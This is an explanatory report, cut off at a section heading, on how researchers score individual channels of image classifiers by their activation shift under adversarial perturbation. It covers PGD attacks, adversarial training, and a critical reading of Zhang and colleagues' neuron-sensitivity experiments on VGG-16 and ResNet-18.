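# Neuron and channel sensitivity scores under adversarial perturbation in image classifiers

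## Units, adversarial images and adversarial training

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures, but researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can make them misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial image. Most research on the problem measures how many pictures a network still classifies correctly under attack. A smaller body of work, most of it from 2019 to 2022, scores each internal element of the network by how much its response changes when the adversarial image replaces the natural one. This section explains what those elements are, how an attack finds its alteration, and what happens when a network trains on attacked images.

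### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, so a picture of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 of them. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In each convolutional layer, a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, slides across the input. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. A nonlinear function is then applied to the result, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each filter produces a two-dimensional map of responses, called a channel. The filters in the next layer take in all the channels of the previous one, so later layers respond to more complicated features. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed this progression in GoogLeNet, where the layers respond first to edges, then to textures, patterns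 and parts of objects.

Near the end of the network the maps have to become a decision. Many networks first apply global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map by its mean. For channel m, with a map fₘ of height H and width W, the pooled response is

aₘ = (1 / (H × W)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ fₘ(i, j)

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, use this operation to get one number per channel per image, which loses information. A 2 × 2 map with the values 0, 1, 1 and 6 has a mean of 2, and so does one with the values 2, 1, 1 and 4. An attack that turned the first map into the second would not change the pooled response.

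The pooled responses form the penultimate layer, which has 512 channels in the networks that Bai and colleagues studied. The final linear layer gives each class k a score, a weighted sum of those responses plus a constant:

zₖ = bₖ + Σₘ wₖₘ · aₘ

The class with the highest score wins. (A further function, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities without changing the winner.)

The full article behind the Google post, also titled *Feature Visualization*, reserves the word "neuron" for one position in one channel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, use it for the whole channel. This makes sense because the same filter, with the same weights, produces every position of a map, so all the positions respond to one pattern in different places. To avoid confusion, this report uses "unit" to mean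 one element of a layer whose response is scored, which in a convolutional layer is a whole channel.

Two datasets and two architectures come up again and again.

- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes.
- ImageNet contains about 14 million larger photographs in more than 20,000 classes. Researchers usually work with a subset of 1,000 classes, or fewer.
- VGG-16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers with fully connected layers on top (a single one in the CIFAR-10 version of Zhang and colleagues).
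- ResNet-18 has 17 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output.

### What counts as adversarial

Let x be a natural image of class y that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial image x′ is close to x, but the network assigns it to another class. Closeness is usually measured by a norm of x′ − x. The images within distance ε of x form a ball around it, and ε is called the perturbation budget.

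The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255, and all of them may do so at once. The same budget is sometimes written as ε = 8. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the changes taken together, and the attacker may distribute them unevenly. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range to one value and none to the rest, or a change of about 2.3/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far more than that budget allows, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

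Both balls are imperfect stand-ins for the set of images that look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the ℓ∞ ball and left richer notions of similarity to later work. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images generated by an attack on their best network at ε = 8/255. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of such images.

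### Projected gradient descent

Every classifier of this kind has a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network with weights θ gives the true class y of image x a high probability. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker changes the image to raise it, with the weights fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether increasing or decreasing each colour value would raise the loss.

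The simplest attack of this sort, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full ε in that direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit, and keep it within the range of valid colours.
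5. Repeat from the second step, a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Suppose a single value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the random start moves it to 103. If its gradient stays positive, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection then returns it to 108, the highest value ε allows. "PGD-20" means 20 rounds of stepping and projecting. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and, if the total difference grows longer than ε, shrinks it back to length ε. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the right one.

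PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They argued that an attack relying on gradients alone will rarely do much better than PGD. This finding also matters for scoring units, because two runs can end at quite different images with almost the same loss, and the units' activations need not change by the same amounts in both.

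### Adversarial training and how far it has come

The standard defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the perturbation and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner part is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation within the budget that hurts most. The outer part is the trainer's: find weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights and then updates the weights on the attacked images with their true labels. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the exact maximum. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD is only approximate, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the adversarial loss went down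 steadily all the same. Training on the one-step attack instead failed at ε = 8. The network learned to cope with the narrow set of images which that attack produces and stayed defenceless against PGD.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on natural images. The wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate.

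Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. Weak attacks made many defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and re-tested 49 published defences with it. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than 30 points lower in eight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one.

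The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. The two numbers after "WideResNet" are the depth and a multiplier for the number of channels.

| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | adversarial, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial, 10 million synthetic images (2022) | 84.59% | 55.54% |
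| ViT-B/2, a transformer | adversarial, 50 million synthetic images, Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | adversarial, 300 million synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the RobustBench record, set in 2024 and still listed first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The transformer result, from Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, comes close. Two reported figures are higher. Bunzel gives 75.28% for a modified version of the record network called MeanSparse, but a tailored attack lowers it to 73.10%. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% for a network that starts from random internal states, under a version of AutoAttack made for randomised models. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench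 excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time because adaptive attacks frequently break them. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about their estimate of human performance on the same images.

Most ResNet-18 models on the leaderboard from 2019 to 2022 score between 38% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues worked with networks of this size and period, so the adversarially trained networks in their studies still fail on roughly half of the attacked images. Network size and training data account for much of the gap between these scores and the record. ResNet-18 remains a common test bed, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for it with a fast form of adversarial training.

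### Why score single units

Robust accuracy records that a network fails on an image. It does not locate the failure, and a score for each unit is meant to do that. Zhang and colleagues start from a simple expectation: if a network withstands an attack, a natural image and its adversarial version should produce similar responses in the hidden layers. Where the responses differ, something inside has given way. At the penultimate layer the link to the class is exact. Write Δaₘ for the activation shift of unit m, its response to the adversarial image minus its response to the natural one. Then the score of class k changes by

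Δzₖ = Σₘ wₖₘ · Δaₘ

Whether a classifier ranks "cat" above "dog" depends on the gap between the two class scores. A shift in a unit's activation changes that gap by the size of the shift times the difference between the unit's weights for the two classes. A unit that shifts by 3 but has equal weights for both classes leaves the gap unchanged, while one that shifts by 0.5 with weights of 2 and −2 changes it by 2. A large shift is therefore not necessarily harmful. The harm is harder to determine in earlier layers, where units affect the class scores nonlinearly.

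Much of this literature uses terms from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and they treat the penultimate-layer activations of a trained network as its features. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for each image. A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on natural images, but small perturbations can reverse its relationship with the label. They claim that standard networks rely on such features and that this makes them vulnerable. For their main evidence, they perturbed CIFAR-10 training images until a standard network put each in some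 other class, relabelled every image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. Although the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have carried features that help predict the class of ordinary images.

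The experiment shows that such features exist, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial images may have other causes too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for images that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than features of the data. Non-robust features may also be recognizable to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small but telling parts of robust features, such as a cat's whiskers. The term "non-robust" has a different meaning for channels. Bai and colleagues call a channel non-robust when natural images of a class seldom activate it, regardless of whether an attacker can flip it.

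Published sensitivity scores measure one of three things: how far a unit moves under an attack on the classifier, how far an attacker can make it move, or how little it must move to change the predicted class. Suppose a unit's activation on a natural image is 1.0. PGD against the classifier raises it to 1.2, a change of 0.2. An attack with the same budget aimed only at this unit raises it to 2.5, a change of 1.5. Raising the unit by hand while holding the rest of its layer fixed changes the predicted class at 1.9, a change of 0.9. The unit looks harmless by the first measure, even though an attacker could push it well past the point where the class would change if the other units stayed fixed. In a real attack, the other units would move too.

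## Neuron sensitivity: the average shift of each unit and its part in misclassification

The easiest way to find the units that an attack disturbs is to run the network on a natural image and its adversarial version and see which responses differ. Zhang and colleagues turned this comparison into a score in 2019 and called it neuron sensitivity. They also claimed that the units with the highest scores contribute most to the network's mistakes under attack. To test the claim, they compared the scores with each unit's contribution to the wrong class, scaled the high-scoring units down, and trained networks to hold those units steady. The final version, published in the 2021 volume of *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing*, revises several of the 2019 experiments, so some results exist in two forms.

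### The score

Let x₁, …, x_N be natural images and let x′ᵢ be the adversarial version of xᵢ. Write Fₗₘ(x) for the response of unit m in layer l, which in a convolutional layer is a whole map of numbers. The neuron sensitivity of that unit is

σₗₘ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Fₗₘ(xᵢ) − Fₗₘ(x′ᵢ)‖₁

The subtraction compares the two maps position by position, and the ℓ1 norm (the double bars with a subscript 1) adds up the absolute differences. Averaging over the N pairs gives one number per unit.

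The 2 × 2 map from the previous section had the values 0, 1, 1 and 6 on the natural image and 2, 1, 1 and 4 on the adversarial one. The absolute differences are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so this pair contributes 4, although the mean of the map is 2 on both images. If a second pair contributes 1, the unit's score is the average of the two, 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues rank the units of each layer by this score and call the top k "sensitive neurons", where k is 20 in some experiments and 10% of the layer in others. The label is relative, so even a layer that the attack hardly disturbs has sensitive neurons.

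Later versions of the formula give different values. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) includes neuron sensitivity among 23 measures of robustness and divides the norm by the number of entries in the map, so the pair above would contribute 1 instead of 4. The division doesn't change the ranking within a layer, because all the layer's channels have maps of the same size, but it greatly affects comparisons between layers. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a map in the first layer has 1,024 positions and one in the last convolutional layer has 4. Without the division, the first layer could look far more sensitive just because its sum covers more positions.

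The code in the MindArmour toolbox (Huawei, 2023) departs further from the formula. It averages each map before subtracting, so a rise in one place cancels a fall in another, and the pair above contributes nothing. It also sums the differences over images instead of averaging them, so doubling the number of images roughly doubles the score. Scores from this toolbox are therefore not comparable with the published ones.

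Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, independently defined nearly the same quantity as neuron sensitivity and called it the vulnerability of a latent feature. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies neuron sensitivity to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, with the aim of finding a small set of units to repair. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020), the sensitivity of a neuron instead refers to how little its output must change to alter the prediction.

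The neuron sensitivity score has no sign, so it does not distinguish units that an attack suppresses from units that it activates. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attacked picture of a boxing ring in which one of the two most disturbed units, which responds to the ropes, is suppressed, while the other, which responds to the people inside the ring, is activated.

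The score is also an average, so a unit that shifts by 0.1 on each of 100 images gets the same score as one that shifts by 10 on one image and not at all on the other 99. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses the average rather than the peak change because a few unusual images may produce the peak. The average is reasonable for describing a whole layer, but it may point to the wrong units as the reason a particular image is misclassified.

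### Comparing sensitivity with importance

A unit can shift a long way without affecting the outcome, so Zhang and colleagues needed a separate measure of how much each unit matters to the wrong answer. They used the penultimate layer, where the class score is a weighted sum. For an adversarial image x′ that the network assigns to class y, the importance of unit m is

φₘ = aₘ(x′) · wᵧₘ

where aₘ(x′) is the unit's activation on the adversarial image and wᵧₘ is its final-layer weight for class y. This is the unit's own term in the score of the wrong class. The attack was targeted PGD, with y as the target class. The networks were VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on 200 of the ImageNet classes.

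Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of units by sensitivity matches their ranking by importance. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four units, two rankings that differ only by swapping the first with the second and the third with the fourth have a correlation of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the correlation averaged 0.428 over the ten target classes and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53.

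The correlation of 0.428 is too high to be an accident. Unrelated rankings of 512 units would typically produce correlations within about 0.04 of zero, and even the lowest of the ten correlations is roughly eight times that. The relationship is still modest, because squaring 0.428 gives 0.18, which means a unit's sensitivity rank accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its importance rank. Many units move a lot but contribute little to the wrong class, or the reverse.

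Part of the correlation, moreover, comes from how Zhang and colleagues define importance. The activation on the adversarial image is the natural activation plus the shift, so

φₘ = aₘ(x) · wᵧₘ + Δaₘ · wᵧₘ

The second term also includes the shift that makes a unit sensitive. A targeted attack is designed to raise the score of class y, so it tends to raise the activations of units with positive weights for y and lower those of units with negative weights. When it raises the activation of a positively weighted unit, the unit's sensitivity and importance both increase by construction.

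Three invented units illustrate the difficulty.

| Unit | Natural activation | Adversarial activation | Weight for the wrong class | Size of shift | Importance | Change in the wrong class's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Unit B is as important as unit A, but it supported the wrong class just as much before the attack, so it did not contribute to the change of answer. Unit C raised the wrong class's score as much as A did, by dropping to zero, but its importance is zero. The measure can therefore overstate the link between sensitivity and error in some cases and understate it in others. A test without the overlap would compute importance on the natural image, as aₘ(x) · wᵧₘ, and check whether attacks disturb the units the network already relies on for class y. The figure of 0.428 supports the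 weaker claim that units that shift far tend to be among those that support the wrong class afterwards, partly because the shift gave them that role.

### Comparing the top-20 lists

Zhang and colleagues also compared the 20 most sensitive units with the 20 most important. In the 2019 version, each adversarial image gave 20 votes to its most important unit, 19 to the next and so on down to 1, and the units with the most votes made up the list for a target class. The journal version compares the lists by their Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of edits that turns one list into the other, and converts it into a similarity:

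similarity = 1 − d / (n₁ + n₂)

with n₁ and n₂ the lengths of the lists. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.554.

Whether an average similarity of 0.554 is high or low depends on how edits are weighted. The weights used for the results must differ from those printed with the formula, because the reported values go as low as 0.46 and the printed weights can't give a value below 0.5. Under the printed weights, which are the usual ones, an insertion, a deletion and a substitution each count as one edit. Two lists of 20 units with nothing in common are then 20 substitutions apart, and their similarity is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. An average of 0.554 would be near the bottom of that scale, about 18 edits away from agreement.

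A likely explanation is the "ratio" function in RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module*, a common Python package, which uses the same formula but allows only insertions and deletions. Replacing one unit with another then takes two edits, so two 20-unit lists with nothing in common are 40 edits apart and score 0. On this scale, the similarity of two such lists is the share of units that appear in both in the same order, and 0.554 corresponds to about 11 of 20. That would be a strong result, because two random lists of 20 from 512 units would have fewer than one unit in common on average.

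Under this explanation, a single pair of 20-unit lists can only score multiples of 0.05, so 0.46 would have to be an average over several pairs. Alternatively, the software may have compared the lists as text, digit by digit, in which case unrelated lists would also match in places and score well above 0. The same published average could therefore mean close agreement or not much, so the rank correlation is the safer of the two results. A count of the units on both lists would show how closely they agree. The 2019 version came close to giving this count by using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units on both lists by the number on either, and it described the overlap as "very high" for all ten target classes.

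### Attacks with different targets

An attack that turns cats into frogs may disturb the same units as one that turns cats into trucks, which would make those units a general weakness of the network, or each wrong class may have its own weak points. Zhang and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by attacking 9,000 CIFAR-10 images for each of the ten target classes and listing the most sensitive 10% of units in every layer. The lists for different targets were similar in early layers and varied a lot in late ones. AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, showed the same pattern for ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to early layers responding to edges and textures, which occur in pictures of every class, while late layers respond to features specific to particular classes.

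The 2019 lists for VGG-16 suggest that the separation by target happens abruptly, nearly all of it in the last few layers. In the fourth convolutional layer, nine of the twelve most sensitive channels are the same for all ten targets. In the seventh, the lists for "airplane" and "cat" share 16 of 25 channels. In the eleventh, 49 of about 50 channels are on every list. In the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, no channel is on all ten lists, though those for "airplane" and "automobile" still share ten channels, about twice what chance would give. The contrast between early and late layers therefore holds at the two ends of this network, but the overlap does not fall steadily in between.

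In the final linear layer, where each unit gives the score for one class, the most sensitive unit was the target class's in all ten cases. This is mainly a useful check on the method, since a targeted attack is designed to raise that score.

The result affects how to interpret sensitivity scores from untargeted attacks, which are more common and move different images into different wrong classes. Suppose a late unit shifts by 5 when the attack ends in "frog" and not at all otherwise. If a tenth of the images end there, its average shift is 0.5, and it ranks below a unit that shifts by 1 every time. But it may be the unit that mattered most for the images misclassified as frogs. A single sensitivity ranking for a late layer therefore combines the rankings for different wrong classes, weighted by how many images end up in each.

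### Scaling the sensitive units down

Correlations and overlaps cannot establish causation, so Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units in a trained VGG-16 by a coefficient β, where β = 1 leaves the network unchanged, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy on natural images fell slightly at β = 0.95 and collapsed near 0.7. Scaling the other units by the same factors reduced accuracy far less.

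The sensitive units therefore contribute substantially to ordinary classification, so a defender cannot simply remove them. This fits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues that standard networks rely on useful, non-robust features. The 2019 version includes another result consistent with this. As β fell from 1, accuracy under attack rose at first, peaking at a β of about 0.85, while natural accuracy fell. Below that point both declined, and both had collapsed by about 0.7. The significance of the rise depends on whether the attacker knew about the scaling, because images computed against the original network would lose some of their effect after almost any change to it.

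There is also a duller explanation for why scaling these particular units is so damaging. Neuron sensitivity is an absolute shift, so it favours units with large responses. A unit that goes from 10 to 11 has shifted by 1, and a unit that goes from 0.2 to 1.0 has shifted by only 0.8, though its response is now five times as large. Now multiply both natural responses by 0.7. The first unit loses 3 and the second loses 0.06. Scaling the top 10% would remove more of the network's signal than scaling other units even if sensitivity to attack had nothing to do with it. The comparison that would separate the two explanations is with units that have equally large natural responses and small shifts. (The sensitivity ratio, which divides each shift by the size of the natural response, corrects for the same problem in the score itself.)

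Scaling a tenth of the units down by 30% can destroy a classifier if it is done in several successive layers, because the cuts compound. A signal that passes through three scaled units arrives at 0.7³, or about a third, of its original strength.

### Holding the sensitive units steady in training

The remaining test changes the sensitivity of the units and observes what happens to robustness, which makes it the best causal evidence in the study. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss of adversarial training:

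L = L_adv(x, x′, y) + λ · Σₗ Σₘ ‖Fₗₘ(x) − Fₗₘ(x′)‖₁

The training loss has two parts. The first is the adversarial training loss, and the second is the sum of the shifts of the sensitive units in a chosen set of layers, weighted by λ. Training with this loss pushes the network to respond to the adversarial image as it does to the natural one, at least in those units. Zhang and colleagues call the method sensitive neuron stabilising. In 2019, they set λ to 5 for VGG-16 and used the last six convolutional layers, which gave the most robust network of the combinations they tried.

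The journal version also applies the penalty to all units and to randomly chosen ones. The robust accuracies under PGD were as follows.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Difference from adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 37.4% | – |
| With sensitive units stabilised | 39.6% | +2.2 |
| With all units stabilised | 37.9% | +0.5 |
| With random units stabilised | 35.5% | −1.9 |

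Penalizing shifts in randomly chosen units made the network less robust, so not every penalty on shifts helps. The 4.1-point gap between penalizing random units and penalizing sensitive ones is the strongest sign that the choice of units matters.

The differences are small enough that sampling error could matter. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 38% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the difference between two such accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.7 points if they were independent. The error is probably smaller here because the networks are tested on the same images. The gains of 2.2 and 4.1 points are well outside the range of sampling error, but the gain of 0.5 points for all units is well within it. This calculation leaves out the variation from retraining the same network from a different random start, which would also change each figure somewhat.

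The 2019 version reports similar gains from stabilising sensitive units in other experiments. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.04% to 48.47%, and AlexNet on ImageNet from 26.44% to 28.53%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on natural images also rose, from 85.16% to 87.24%. Three gains of 2.1 to 2.4 points are unlikely to be due to chance in the test images or random starts.

The strength of the attack is a more serious worry. PGD ran for 10 steps, with a step size of ε/√10 in the journal version and ε/10 in the 2019 version. More steps can lower a network's robust accuracy by several points, as they did for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Some networks lose more than others, which could distort the comparison between them. Guo and colleagues tested four adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that their robust accuracy was 0.6 to 5.2 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

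One of the four, adversarial logit pairing, closely resembles the stabilising method. It penalises differences between the class scores of the natural and the adversarial image, where Zhang and colleagues penalise differences in hidden units. In the tests of Guo and colleagues, it scored 39.8% under PGD and 37.7% under AutoAttack, while plain adversarial training scored 35.1% and 34.5%, so its lead shrank from 4.7 points to 3.2. If the stabilising method's lead of 2.2 points also shrank by 1.5, it would fall to 0.7, about the size of the sampling error. The penalty may train the network to resist the particular adversarial images that PGD finds, in which case part of the apparent gain would disappear under a different attack.

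The comparison with all units has a separate problem, because the penalty adds up the shifts without averaging them. Applying it to every unit in a layer therefore involves about ten times as many terms as applying it to the top 10%. With the same λ, the penalty is much stronger, and the network may lose robustness because the penalty outweighs the classification loss. Penalising random units involves as many terms as penalising sensitive ones, but the shifts are smaller, so the total penalty is weaker. Unless λ is adjusted for each version, the versions differ in the strength of the penalty as well as in the choice of units. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that insensitive units contribute meaningless gradients. In 2019 they found a larger difference when they combined the penalty with ordinary training on natural images. VGG-16 then resisted 16.95% of PGD attacks with sensitive units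 stabilised and 9.27% with all units stabilised. The same imbalance in the penalty could also account for this difference.

Madaan and colleagues penalise the shifts of all units, averaging them over the units of each layer and then over the layers so that the penalty does not grow with the number of units. They report better robustness than earlier methods, and higher natural accuracy than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also removed the most vulnerable units during training, so their result does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Still, it makes it hard to conclude from a half-point gain that stabilising every unit is a poor idea.

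The training test also does not trace the errors of any existing network to its sensitive units. The penalty changes weights throughout the network, so the resulting network may classify images differently from the one whose units Zhang and colleagues ranked. A more direct experiment would keep the weights fixed, give the network adversarial images, reset the sensitive units to their values on the corresponding natural images, and count how often the correct class is restored. In the penultimate layer, resetting unit m subtracts wₖₘ · Δaₘ from the score of every class k, so anyone with the recorded activations could calculate how many of the errors depend on the top 10% of units.

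## How activation shifts grow through the layers of standard and adversarially trained networks

The small difference between a natural image and its adversarial version becomes a large one somewhere between the pixels and the class scores. Neuron sensitivity is a poor measure of where this happens because it tends to be higher in layers with large ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each shift by the unit's natural response, while Madaan and colleagues kept the absolute shifts and averaged them over each layer and then over the network. Both groups compared standard and adversarially trained versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

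### The sensitivity ratio

With the same notation as before, the sensitivity ratio of unit m in layer l is

rₗₘ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Fₗₘ(xᵢ) − Fₗₘ(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / ‖Fₗₘ(xᵢ)‖₁

The 2 × 2 map that went from 0, 1, 1 and 6 to 2, 1, 1 and 4 has a shift of 4 and a natural response of 8, so its ratio is 0.5. Multiplying all the unit's responses by ten would not change the ratio. If an attack reduces a unit's response to zero, the ratio is 1. For a single image, the ratio is at most 1 plus the size of the adversarial response divided by the size of the natural one, so a ratio of 5 means that the unit responds at least four times as strongly to the adversarial image as to the natural one.

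Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio for PGD attacks with ε from 1 to 8 (out of 255). Their standard network classified 91.1% of natural images correctly and 0.1% of attacked images at ε = 8. The adversarially trained network, trained on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, reached 85.1% and 37.2%. These are some of the ratios for the last four convolutional layers and the ReLUs that follow them.

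| Layer | Standard, ε = 1 | Standard, ε = 4 | Standard, ε = 8 | Adv. trained, ε = 1 | Adv. trained, ε = 4 | Adv. trained, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| ReLU10 | 2.14 | 7.08 | 9.96 | 0.57 | 1.54 | 2.52 |
| conv11 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| ReLU11 | 4.26 | 7.63 | 9.12 | 0.68 | 1.89 | 3.22 |
| conv12 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
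| ReLU12 | 5.43 | 19.24 | 20.59 | 0.48 | 2.37 | 4.05 |
| conv13 | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| ReLU13 | 7.36 | 15.06 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 4.03 | 8.24 |

This comparison covers only the convolutional layers, because the ReLU layers need separate treatment. At ε = 8, the ratio rises from 1.18 at conv10 to 1.88 at conv13 in the standard network, and from 0.42 to 0.66 in the adversarially trained network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows faster in the standard network. Its absolute increase is larger, at 0.70 against 0.24, but the proportional increase is almost the same in both networks, a factor of about 1.6. Most of the difference between the networks must therefore arise before conv10. The ratio otherwise grows steadily, but in the adversarially trained network it falls from conv12 to conv13 at every ε.

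In the adversarially trained network, the ratio at conv10 is 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24 for ε from 1 to 4, which is proportional to two decimal places. At larger budgets the growth is slightly less than proportional, although Zhang and colleagues call it directly proportional throughout. At conv12, proportional growth from ε = 1 would give a ratio of 1.28 at ε = 8, but the measured ratio is 0.89. In the standard network, growth slows at much smaller budgets. The ratio at conv13 is already 1.48 at ε = 2 and rises by only 0.40 between ε = 2 and ε = 8.

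Zhang and colleagues attribute the flattening to denoising by the intermediate layers, but saturation is a simpler explanation. PGD reduces the standard network's accuracy to 20.6% at ε = 2 and 2.5% at ε = 4. Once the late channels respond much as they would to an image of another class, increasing ε has little further effect on them. If the intermediate layers removed noise, the ratio should fall from one to the next, but in the standard network it rises from conv10 to conv13 at every ε.

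The flattening also means that the gap between the networks depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At conv13, the standard network's ratio is about ten times the adversarially trained network's at ε = 1 but not quite three times at ε = 8. Reporting only ε = 8, the usual choice, understates the difference.

### Does adversarial training work by reducing the shifts?

Zhang and colleagues claim that adversarial training makes networks robust by making their units insensitive. In their plots of individual layers, neuron sensitivity is lower across all units in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one. They found the same for Inception-V3 (a deeper network with parallel branches in each block) on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

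The evidence is weaker near the output than it looks. PGD at ε = 8 fools the standard network on nearly every image but fails on more than 40% of the images that the adversarially trained network classifies correctly without an attack. The averages for the adversarially trained network thus mix successful and failed attacks, and a failed attack will usually leave late-layer activations closer to their values on the unattacked image. Low shifts in those layers may therefore only reflect that the prediction did not change. A fairer test of whether the adversarially trained network shifts less would use only successful attacks on both networks.

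This objection is weaker for the early layers, which are further from the decision. Zhang and colleagues found lower shifts in the first convolutional layer too, which are harder to explain as a by-product of classifying the image correctly.

### Random noise and the error amplification effect

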